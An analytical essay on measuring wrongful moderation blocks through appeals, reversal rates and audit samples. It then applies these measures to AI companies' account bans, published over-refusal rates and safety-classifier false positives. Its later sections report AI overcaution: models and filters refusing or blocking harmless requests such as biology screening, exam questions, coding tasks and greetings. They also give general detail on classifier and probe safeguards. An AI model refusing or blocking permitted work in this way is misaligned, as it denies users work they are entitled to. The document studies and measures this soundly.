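Write N for the number of blocks, A for the number of appeals against them that the platform has decided, and R for the number of reversals. W is the share of the N blocks that were wrong, which is the false discovery rate. Suppose for now that the platform decides every appeal correctly. Then the R blocks it reversed were wrong, and the A − R blocks it upheld were right. Nobody has reviewed the other N − A. If all of those were right, W is R/N, and if all of them were wrong, W is (N − A + R)/N. The true value lies somewhere between:

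**R/N ≤ W ≤ (N − A + R)/N**

If a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, decides 60,000 appeals and reverses 24,000 removals, then between 2.4% and 96.4% of its removals were wrong. The range is 94 percentage points wide because users did not appeal 94% of the removals.

The upper limit is rarely useful, and it holds only if the platform is right whenever it rejects an appeal. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the removals it reviewed, so platforms evidently uphold some of their mistakes.

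The lower limit is much more reliable. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, shows that it holds regardless of who appeals. If only stubborn or well-informed users complain, R will miss many mistakes, but each reversal still represents one. Unrepresentative appeals can make the lower limit too low to be informative, but not too high. Wrongly rejected appeals also only lower it.

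Reversals that don't correct a mistake can make the lower limit too high. A platform may restore a post out of goodwill, or because its rules have changed since the removal. If ε is the share of such reversals, the lower limit becomes (1 − ε)R/N. Agarwal and colleagues consider a platform that aims to keep wrongful removals below 3% and reverses 47,000 of a million removals. It has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals didn't correct a mistake. They recommend publishing this break-even value so that readers can judge whether that many reversals could have been goodwill.

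A platform can lower R/N without correcting any mistakes, by rejecting more appeals or allowing appeals against fewer decisions, so a small R/N is not evidence of good moderation.

### How the choice to appeal affects the reversal rate

The reversal rate, r = R/A, is 40% in the example. Whether it is anywhere near W depends on who appeals. Let a be the share of rightly blocked users who appeal, and suppose that wrongly blocked users are k times as likely to do so. The W × N wrong blocks then lead to k × a × W × N appeals, which all succeed if the platform decides correctly. The (1 − W) × N right blocks lead to a × (1 − W) × N appeals, which all fail. Dividing the successful appeals by the total cancels a and N:

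**r = kW / (kW + 1 − W)**

Solving for W gives:

**W = r / (r + k(1 − r))**

If wrongly and rightly blocked users are equally likely to appeal, k is 1 and W equals r. If wrongly blocked users are more likely to appeal, W is lower than r, so the reversal rate is an upper limit on the wrongful share. If they are less likely to appeal, W is higher than r. The table shows W for three reversal rates. The 30% rate covers all EU platforms since the DSA took effect, and the 46.2% rate is TikTok's for the second half of 2025.

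| k | W if r is 10% | W if r is 30% | W if r is 46.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.2% | 46.2% | 63.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 17.6% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 7.9% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |
| 35 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

A platform with a reversal rate of 30% could therefore be wrong in nearly half its blocks or in about one in 80. It could also have a lower W than a platform with a reversal rate of 10%, if its wrongly blocked users were much more likely to appeal.

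The value of k has a ceiling because no more than 100% of wrongly blocked users can appeal. In the example with a million removals, k can't exceed about 27. At that value, all 24,000 wrongly blocked users have appealed and W is at its lower limit of 2.4%.

### What is known about who appeals

Many people don't appeal because they don't know that they can, or don't know that anything happened. *Are you aware of your rights online?* describes a survey of 3,000 adults that Traficom, the Finnish communications agency, commissioned in late 2025. Only 28% knew their rights when a service removes or restricts content. Among those who had faced a restriction on their own content or account, 44% said they had received a notice with reasons, 38% a notice without reasons and 16% no notice.

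If a missing notice is equally likely after right and wrong blocks, it doesn't change k or the reversal rate, but it reduces R and therefore the lower limit. A notice without reasons may also change k. A nurse whose drawing was blocked and someone who posted pornography can't easily tell whether an appeal is worthwhile if they don't know which rule they supposedly broke, so they may appeal at more similar rates.

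Distrust may also keep people from appealing. Das NETTZ (2025), a German organisation that works against online hate speech, studied why people do or don't report problematic content. About half of those surveyed had reported something, and younger, well-educated and politically engaged people were more likely to have done so. Reasons for not reporting included distrust of the platforms, a feeling that it was futile, lack of interest and unclear procedures. Defending one's own post differs from reporting someone else's, but an appeal goes to the same company and may seem just as futile. If so, a larger share of the mistakes that affect older and less educated users will go unappealed.

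The best evidence on how effort affects appeals comes from an experiment on Reddit, where volunteer moderators run each community and decide appeals from people they have banned. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) worked with r/pics, a community of more than 29 million users. For four months, each person who appealed was randomly assigned either Reddit's usual process or a longer one, which first asked about their past behaviour and their understanding of the community's rules. About 70% of people in the longer process gave up, including the writers of 91.3% of the appeals with toxic language. Moderators saw only 30% of the appeals in the longer process but granted roughly as many as in the usual one.

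Suppose 1,000 people in each group appealed and the moderators granted 100 appeals in each. The reversal rate would be 10% with the usual process and 33% with the longer one, even though the bans were equally justified. By the formula, the extra questions would multiply k by 4.5. Two platforms with identical error rates could therefore report very different reversal rates just because one has a longer appeal form.

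The Reddit moderators considered both whether a ban had been a mistake and whether the user had reflected on their behaviour, so some of the bans they overturned were probably justified. The experiment is good evidence that the effort of appealing affects who appeals, but not that the people who persisted had been wrongly banned.

The risk of a penalty should also raise k. Maynard counted 1.65 million suspensions for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025, and the risk of suspension should worry people who know they broke the rules more than people who think they didn't.

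Sometimes very few people appeal, even though most appeals succeed. YouTube's Content ID system looks for copyrighted material in uploaded videos and makes claims on behalf of the owners. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of that year's 2.2 billion claims, and that more than 65% of the disputes ended in their favour. They disputed 0.54% of the automated claims. If 65% of those disputes succeeded, the limits on W would be 0.35% and 99.8%. The lower limit could be too high, because an uploader also wins when the claimant doesn't respond in time, even if the claim was correct.

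None of these sources measures k. A platform could measure it by having reviewers judge a random sample of its blocks, then checking which ones users had appealed. If users had appealed 30% of the wrongful blocks and 3% of the correct ones, k would be 10. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this item-by-item matching would usually work, because audit samples contain so few successful appeals.

Outsiders can roughly estimate k from a platform's reversal rate, r, and its reported precision. Rearranging the formula gives k = r/(1 − r) × (1 − W)/W, where W is one minus precision. With the figures for late 2025, k is about 2 for Snapchat. For YouTube, it is 0.7 using the precision for user content and 2.7 using the precision for advertisements, but YouTube's overall reversal rate doesn't separate the two. These values deserve little weight because the precision figures cover only automated decisions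 and may come from unrepresentative samples. For TikTok, the result is 35, which is impossible.

### TikTok's figures for late 2025

TikTok decided 15.4 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025 and reversed its decision in 46.2% of them, or about 7.1 million. Its periodic report for the same months lists 258.7 million restrictions imposed on its own initiative, according to Trujillo and colleagues. Dividing the reversals by the restrictions gives a lower limit of 2.75% on W. But TikTok's stated precision of 97.6% implies that only 2.4% of the restrictions, or 6.2 million, were wrong, which is 0.9 million fewer than it reversed. About 115% of the wrongly blocked users would have had to appeal for k to be 35.

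The true discrepancy is probably larger, because W equals the lower limit only if every wrongly blocked user appealed and won. If half of them did, W would be 5.5%. TikTok filed only 169.2 million such restrictions in the DSA database, and using that total also raises the lower limit to 4.2%.

The gap may exist because some of the reversals concerned other kinds of decision. About 13% of the reversals, or 0.9 million, would be enough to close it. Automattic counts appeals by users separately from appeals by people who reported content on Tumblr, but the EU template combines them. TikTok imposed only about 96,000 restrictions after reports of illegal content, so those can't explain much of the gap. Most of the 0.9 million would have to be successful complaints about posts that TikTok had left up, which seems like a lot.

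The reversals and restrictions reported for the second half of 2025 may not cover the same decisions either. Users have six months to complain, so some of the reversals must concern restrictions from the first half of 2025, and some complaints about the second half will have arrived in 2026. If TikTok imposed similar numbers of restrictions in each period, the two effects would roughly cancel out. Agarwal and colleagues insist on counting only reversals of the decisions in N, however late they come, because otherwise the lower limit can exceed the true value.

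The 97.6% precision figure also covers only automated decisions. TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. If the same split applied to all 258.7 million restrictions, human moderators would have made about 16 million of them. An 8% error rate in their decisions, together with the automated errors, would account for all the reversals. But if only half of the wrongly blocked users appealed and won, the moderators would have to have been wrong more than half the time, which is hard to believe.

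Lenient reversals are a more plausible explanation. If TikTok restored about 13% of the posts out of goodwill or to save time, the contradiction disappears. TikTok could test this by having reviewers judge a sample of the successful appeals again without telling them the outcome.

TikTok may also define an error differently in its precision figure. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when it removed 27.8 million items. For the second half, it reported about 112 million removals, including comments for the first time, with a precision of 97.6% and an accuracy of 91.8%. TikTok's moderation probably didn't get that much worse in six months, so TikTok likely changed what it measured. Agarwal and colleagues point out that EU rules allow a platform to define accuracy as the share of decisions that nobody overturned on appeal. If TikTok did that, which is only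 a guess, the 2.4% would itself measure reversals. That would explain why it is so close to 2.75%, and comparing the two wouldn't show how many mistakes went unappealed.

Finally, the 2.4% may be slightly off by chance. If TikTok checked fewer than about 7,000 decisions, the margin of error would cover 2.75%.

TikTok's worldwide figures also suggest that 2.4% is too low, at least for videos. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.95 million, or 4.4%, after further review, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. In the fourth quarter it reinstated 8.36 million of 175.3 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The 2.4% could apply to these videos only if nearly half of the reinstatements did not correct mistakes.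 But the EU figures include comments and advertisements, where TikTok may make fewer mistakes.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that comparing reversals with an audit tests the measurements rather than the moderation, so none of this proves that TikTok moderates badly. Suppose a platform's share of wrongful decisions rises from 2% to 10% and its audit correctly measures 10%. Genuine reversals still can't exceed the number of mistakes estimated from the audit, so the comparison doesn't reveal the decline. Reversals can reveal a decline in quality only if the platform has committed to a target in advance, which the DSA doesn't require. When reversals do exceed the audit's figure, Agarwal and colleagues recommend first checking whether the two cover the same decisions.

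### How large an audit sample needs to be

An audit sample avoids the problem of who appeals. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, describe estimating precision this way as statistically simple, although borderline posts can be difficult to judge. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the number of blocks to review is:

**n = 1.96² × W(1 − W) / e²**

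If W is around 10%, the platform needs to review a sample of about 3,460 blocks to estimate it to within one percentage point, or 865 to estimate it to within two. The total number of blocks hardly matters, so a platform that removes 250 million posts needs no larger a sample than one that removes a million. Lower error rates need a finer margin. TikTok would need to review about 14,400 decisions to measure an error rate of 2.4% to within a quarter of a point.

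This isn't much work for a large company. An annotator for Wei and colleagues labelled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that pace, 3,460 items would take less than six hours. Comments are short, and the annotator was only looking for personal attacks, but even at three minutes per item, the review would take 173 hours, about a month's work for one person.

A simple random sample can miss problems in small categories. Suppose a platform removes 900,000 posts as spam, 2% of them by mistake, and 100,000 for nudity, 30% of them by mistake. W is then 4.8%. A random sample of 1,000 removals would contain only about 100 for nudity, so the margin of error for nudity would be nine points. Stratified sampling means drawing a separate random sample from each category. If each sample contains 500 removals, the margin for nudity falls to four points, and the margin for W falls from 1.3 points to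 1.2.

The platform then has to weight each category's rate by the category's size: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. A plain average of the two rates would give 16%, more than three times the true rate.

### Correcting for the reviewers' own mistakes

A larger sample doesn't make the reviewers any more accurate. Let S be the share of wrongful blocks that they recognise as wrong, and C the share of right blocks that they confirm as right. The wrongful share they measure, M, consists of the wrongful blocks they catch and the right blocks they mistakenly call wrong:

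**M = S × W + (1 − C) × (1 − W)**

Solving for W gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to correct disease rates for imperfect tests:

**W = (M + C − 1) / (S + C − 1)**

In the earlier example, reviewers mislabel 5% of correct removals and 5% of wrongful ones, so they measure a precision of 86% when the true figure is 90%. The measured share of wrongful removals, M, is therefore 14%, and the formula gives (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 10%, which is the true share. If reviewers instead accept three in ten wrongful removals but never reject a correct one, they measure 7%, and the formula gives 0.07 / 0.7, which is again 10%.

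The correction matters most when mistakes are rare. Suppose reviewers judge 2.4% of removals wrongful, the same share as TikTok's. If they recognise 90% of wrongful removals but also call 2% of correct ones wrong, the true share is only about 0.5%, and their result overstates it about fivefold. If they recognise only 60% of wrongful removals but never call a correct one wrong, the true share is 4%, and their result understates it by 40%.

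A platform can estimate S and C by having a panel of experts rejudge part of the sample. Those estimates have margins of error too, which make the corrected figure less certain. The correction also fails if the experts misread the rules in the same way as the reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the same misreading could affect appeals, since the people who decide them often have the same training. If everyone at the platform wrongly thinks the rules forbid medical drawings of breasts, the audit will count those removals as correct and the platform will reject the appeals.

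### Why recall costs more to estimate

When Wei and colleagues wrote their paper, the DSA required "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation but didn't define accuracy. They argued that platforms should report precision and recall, because each corresponds to a right that the law has to balance. A platform with low precision suppresses legitimate speech, and one with low recall leaves up content such as hate speech, which can violate the right to non-discrimination. The EU template later required both measures, along with accuracy.

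Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a moderation filter. In one test, a simple filter removed every comment that contained at least one of ten keywords. The test used about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which human annotators had rated toxic. The filter was almost 95% accurate, but only 58% of the comments it removed were toxic, and it caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

To estimate precision, reviewers look only at what the platform blocked, where mistakes are often fairly common. To estimate recall, they also have to find the violations the platform missed, which may be one in a thousand of the posts it left up. Wei and colleagues calculated how many randomly chosen items people would have to label to estimate shares of different sizes. Their margins of error are relative to the share, so with a 20% margin, an estimate of 1% could be off by 0.2 percentage points.

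| True share | Labels needed for a 20% margin | Labels needed for a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 865 | 3,458 |
| 1% | 9,508 | 38,031 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 | 383,762 |

If 10% of a platform's blocks are wrong and 0.1% of the posts it leaves up break the rules, estimating the rate of missed violations takes about 111 times as many labels as estimating the rate of wrongful blocks with the same relative margin of error.

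Wei and colleagues used stratified sampling to reduce the number of labels needed for a 20% margin from 2,247 to about 940. They trained a classifier to score each comment that the keyword filter had left up, then sorted the comments by score into eight groups of equal size. People labelled 50 comments from each group as a pilot. They then concentrated further labelling on the groups where toxic and harmless comments were most mixed, since a few labels are enough for a group that is almost entirely harmless. Because people make the final judgement, a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result.

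Wei and colleagues also tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit communities, where it saved between 15% and 42% of the labels. Estimated recall ranged from about 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. These recall estimates are upper limits, because the removed comments weren't available and the researchers had to assume that every one was a personal attack. Moderators in r/legaladvice remove many comments just for being off topic, so the true figure there may be much lower.

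A company that only wants to know its false positive rate can avoid most of this expense, because the conversion formula in the first section doesn't require recall.

User reports can provide an upper limit on recall with little effort, just as appeals provide a lower limit on W. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes a million posts and later confirms 140,000 reports of violations it missed. Even if every removal was correct, recall can't be above 1,000,000 / 1,140,000, or 87.7%. The million has to include every violating post the platform removed, by any method, or the limit will be too low.

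### What appeals add to an audit

Reviewers in an audit can misjudge a post because they don't know what the user knows. If the nurse's drawing has no caption, a reviewer may not realise that it shows how to check a breast for lumps, and may confirm the removal. An appeal lets the nurse explain. Atreja and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who could add an explanation to an appeal used it to defend themselves and provide context. Platforms that don't allow explanations lose this information. The European Commission has provisionally found that Meta is one of these platforms.

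New context complicates the lower limit on W. Agarwal and colleagues exclude reversals that depend on new evidence, because the first decision may have been reasonable given what the platform knew. But if the rules permit medical images, removing the drawing was a wrongful block even if the platform could not have known it was medical. Platforms should therefore record which reversals depended on new evidence, so that others can include or exclude them.

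Appeals can also reveal a new fault sooner than a periodic audit. Davy reports that Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that Meta was wrongly blocking more content. Meta probably did make more mistakes, but W didn't necessarily rise, since mistakes would also double if Meta removed twice as much with the same error rate. The increase in successful appeals was a good reason to audit nudity removals, but it couldn't show whether the filter had become less accurate.

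Appeals can show that too many removals were wrong before all the appeals have arrived, because the lower limit on wrongful removals can only rise as more appeals succeed. Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of a million removals will be wrong, but a fault will eventually lead it to reverse 150,000 of them. The broken promise will be clear once the platform has reversed more than 30,000, a fifth of the eventual total.

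Smaller faults may not show up in the overall figures. Suppose an update to the nudity filter wrongly removes 2,000 medical drawings among a million removals. A random audit of 3,460 removals would include about seven of them, too few to move the measured error rate beyond its margin of error. But if one in ten of the affected users appealed, the platform would receive 200 similar complaints. Anyone reading them would probably notice the pattern within days, and the platform could then audit a separate sample of medical images to estimate how many it had wrongly removed.

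## What do AI companies publish about wrongful blocks and bans?

Twice a year, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it has banned, how many users appealed and how many bans it overturned. Those totals show that at least 0.37% of its bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong, and the true share could be far higher. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies compared here, also publish results on refusals of single requests, mostly for prompts they chose themselves. A few figures come from real traffic, but they either mix justified blocks with wrongful ones or cover only one kind of request.

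### Anthropic's account bans

The series begins with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and continues in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and two later editions, from January and July 2026. The last three columns of the table are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Reversal rate | Lowest possible share of wrong bans |
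|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

At most 96.9% of the bans in the first half of 2026 were wrong. This upper limit is so high because nobody contested about 11 million of the bans. A closer estimate depends on who appeals. If wrongly and rightly banned users are equally likely to appeal, 10.6% of the bans were wrong, or about 1.2 million. If wrongly banned users are five times as likely to appeal, the share is 2.3%, or about 260,000.

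Even the reversal rate is uncertain, because Anthropic appears to count appeals filed, some of which may still have been awaiting a decision. Anthropic warns on its help page for banned users that replies are taking longer than normal. If it had decided only 300,000 of the 398,000 appeals by the end of June, the reversal rate would be 14%.

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Users appealed nearly the same share of bans as before but won three times as often. If users were as willing to appeal as before and Anthropic reviewed appeals by the same standard, the share of wrong bans roughly tripled. But Anthropic may have become more lenient in its reviews, and the totals aren't enough to tell which happened.

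Anthropic gives no reason for the eightfold rise. It expanded its listed grounds for a ban, but too early to explain the rise. The two 2025 editions mention only breaches of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may use Claude for. The January 2026 edition added breaches of the terms of service and the supported regions policy, but reported only 1.45 million bans.

Stricter enforcement is one possible cause. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in its filing to go public that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company warned that tighter restrictions on them could slow its growth. This revenue share doesn't explain the number of bans, though, since a few large customers can account for a lot of revenue.

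Anthropic may also have had more users, or more people opening accounts in bulk. It doesn't report its total number of accounts alongside the bans, so outsiders can't work out what share it banned. The appeal rate hardly changed, but it should have fallen if the extra bans had mostly hit throwaway accounts and the earlier bans had not.

Many of these bans have nothing to do with what anyone asked Claude. For example, Anthropic bans people for opening an account from an unsupported location, so a nurse who signed up while travelling in one could lose the account before asking Claude anything. If Anthropic later restored it, the case would count as an overturned ban, but it would not involve over-refusal. Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason, so outsiders can't separate these cases from bans over harmless requests that the company mistook for misuse.

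### Refusal rates on the companies' own prompts

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, includes over-refusal rates for five models. Anthropic sent each model prompts in seven languages that touch on 16 sensitive areas but are appropriate to answer. It then counted the share that the model declined:

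| Model | Refused without a system prompt | Refused on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not available there |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The second column is closer to what people experience in Anthropic's own app because it includes the instructions that Anthropic places before each conversation there. Those instructions make the models more cautious. With them, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 99.53% of harmful prompts, up from 94.67%, but it also began to refuse a few acceptable ones.

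Both columns leave out filter blocks, because Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. This is a serious omission for Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but has stricter filters on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. The 0.34% covers only model refusals, and people who work in those fields may run into the filters much more often.

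The prompts also seem fairly easy. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of them without a system prompt, but in Jordan's test it refused 6.2% of OR-Bench's hard set, about 70 times the rate. Neither figure measures how often it refuses in ordinary use.

Over-refusal can be much more common in one kind of work than it is overall. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that, on cybersecurity coding tasks, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

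The gap is larger still in *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested language models on screening biological sequences. Each model received 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 declined to screen 37 of the harmless ones, Opus 4.8 declined 18, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 declined none. Sonnet 5 also declined 57 of the toxin stand-ins, and Opus 4.8 declined 71. Those refusals were arguably mistakes too, because the task was to spot dangerous sequences.

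OpenAI compared its model GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests, some from real use and some from people hired to attack the model. In its safety overview, OpenAI reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely and unnecessarily refused harmless ones less often. This suggests that Astra didn't become safer just by refusing more.

According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI reported before the release that Astra refused 91.5% of known attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave no figure for wrongful blocks, conceding only that the safeguards would create more friction at launch than it wanted.

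### Tests of filters on real traffic

Anthropic has also tested its filters separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described filters that it trains on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. These filters resisted attacks without refusing a significant amount of user traffic. They did much worse on specialised questions, wrongly blocking 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder collection written by experts.

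The average block rate over all traffic can hide a problem like this. If one request in 1,000 were an advanced chemistry question and the filter blocked 26% of those, the blocks would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate. At the same level of robustness to attacks, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of the harmless questions, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough at chemistry.

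*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reduced the computation its filters need by running the most compute-intensive classifier only on content that an earlier check had flagged. The filters also assess each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes harmful requests harder to disguise. For future work, the paper suggests training on data that better represents production traffic. This matters for over-refusal because a filter trained on few ordinary chemistry questions may not recognise them as harmless.

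Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter follows the same design. All traffic is checked by a probe, which is a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's services, the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests.

To test this filter, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic that users had sent to Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. Anthropic counts work such as writing secure code, patching a known flaw and responding to a break-in as defensive. It then compared how many of these sessions different models' filters blocked. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's.

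This figure comes closer to measuring over-refusal in real use than anything else Anthropic reports in the card. It is the share of real work blocked, counting only work that a judge found acceptable, so it is a false positive rate and doesn't depend on who complains. But it covers only defensive cybersecurity work. The judge was a language model, which may misread the same requests that the filter misreads. And security professionals who had stopped using Claude because of earlier blocks wouldn't be in the sample.

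A second test covered searches for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a program. Anthropic again used real traffic and a language model as judge, but it took the sample from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked up. If those probes resemble the one in the filter, the sample will contain too many requests of the kind the filter detects, and the sample's block rate will be higher than the rate for vulnerability work in general.

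In this test, Fable 5.1 blocked defensive work less often than Fable 5, partly because the rules changed. Fable 5.1 allows everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable form of a program. Some requests that Fable 5 blocked in line with its rules are now permitted, so a lower block rate doesn't necessarily mean the filter makes fewer mistakes.

Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs (the form that computers run) because attackers are more likely to need these searches. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons for them, but blocking those people isn't over-refusal, because the rules forbid the request.

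### Fewer than 5% of sessions

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that its safeguards caught some harmless requests and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. This figure includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrongful block.

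It also counts sessions rather than requests, as Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out. A session may be one question or an eight-hour job in which the model works on its own. If the filter blocks each request with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one block in a session of n requests is:

**Share of sessions with a block = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

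If a filter blocks at least one request in 5% of sessions, and each session has a single request, it blocks 5% of requests. If each session has 100 requests, it blocks only about 0.05% of them, assuming that blocks are independent. They aren't, because someone who works on viruses all day will trigger the filter repeatedly while most people never do. The average for all sessions is therefore a poor guide to the risk for either group.

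The hidden restriction on building frontier language models is an extreme case. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Anthropic expected the 0.03% of traffic affected to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all of it came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the restriction would have affected 30% of their requests. They probably sent more than average, which would make the share smaller but still far above 0.03%.

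Some of those requests came from people who were breaking the rules. Willison (2026) quotes the system card's explanation that using Claude to develop competing models already violated Anthropic's terms of service. The estimate doesn't separate those people from others whose work only looked similar.

### Evidence from benchmarks and blocked users

Companies that test AI models also triggered Fable 5's filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis tested the model before launch, it fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. These are shares of test questions, which include far more science than most people's conversations do.

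Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model except for the filters, so comparing them isolates the filters' effect. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards. According to paddo, the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

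The filter probably stopped more than 5.1% of the tasks, because the weaker model that took over will have solved some of them. Suppose Mythos 5.1 would have solved 80% of the blocked tasks and the weaker model solved 40%. Each block then reduces the number of solved tasks by 0.4 on average, so a loss of 5.1 points means the filter stopped about 13% of all tasks.

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 to reduce false positives. The change cut blocks by about 85% but kept the restrictions on dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This gives a rough idea of the earlier false discovery rate. If people asked the same questions as before, and every block that disappeared had been wrongful, at least 85% of the earlier biology blocks were mistakes. The share would be lower if the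 looser filter now also misses some forbidden requests.

That kind of change also limits how long any outside measurement stays valid. seconds0's *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* tested Fable 5 on harmless exam questions, with Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that Anthropic can retune the filter on its servers without changing the model, so a later test could give different rates.

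Individual complaints are hard to interpret. The Executive Brief reports that Fable 5 blocked a session at "hello" for Mike Famulare, a scientist who models the spread of disease. Claude's filters check everything the model reads, so files or instructions about disease already in the session, rather than the greeting, could have triggered the block. It was just as wrongful for the user either way, but a count of blocked messages would record a harmless greeting, and a reviewer who saw only that message wouldn't see what triggered the block.

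At least one Anthropic employee also thought the filters were too strict. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) describes similar complaints from users of Google's Gemini app, who say an update in late August made it refuse harmless fiction and role-play. When one user asked how to convert a document to Markdown, a simple text format, the app treated the question as a security risk. The app's average rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed. The drop suggests that something went wrong, but it doesn't measure how many requests Gemini refused, because annoyed users are more likely to write reviews and an update can annoy them in other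 ways.

### How users can contest a block

Users banned by Anthropic can log in and fill out an appeal form. A member of an organisation whose account Anthropic has paused can request a review, and users who receive a warning can contest it by email. None of these routes covers a single refusal or filter block. In those cases, the user can rephrase the request, try another model or give a thumbs-down, but a thumbs-down isn't an appeal because nobody has to decide the case or reply.

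OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes a similar process. Users can appeal by email or through customer support if they think OpenAI made a mistake, and OpenAI may reassess the decision based on any new information they provide. The measures it lists include account restrictions, warnings and limits on sharing content, but not refusals by the model.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the number of government requests for user data and the number of reports about child sexual abuse material (126,597 in the first half of 2026). It links to separate reports under the DSA, but has no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. These counts therefore can't be used to calculate limits for OpenAI like those that apply to Anthropic's bans.

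With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a check before a block. According to Notebookcheck, users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have to review an action flagged by the safeguards before the model continues, while a flagged task sent through the API stops. The review makes false alarms less disruptive because honest users can carry on. But a log of these reviews couldn't be used to count mistaken flags, because people with bad intentions would approve their own actions too.

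Both companies offer special access to professionals whose work the filters block. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted people and organisations a version of Mythos 5.1 with looser biology filters. Its Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work with Opus 5, and Anthropic planned to extend it to Mythos 5.1. OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers, and planned to open them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

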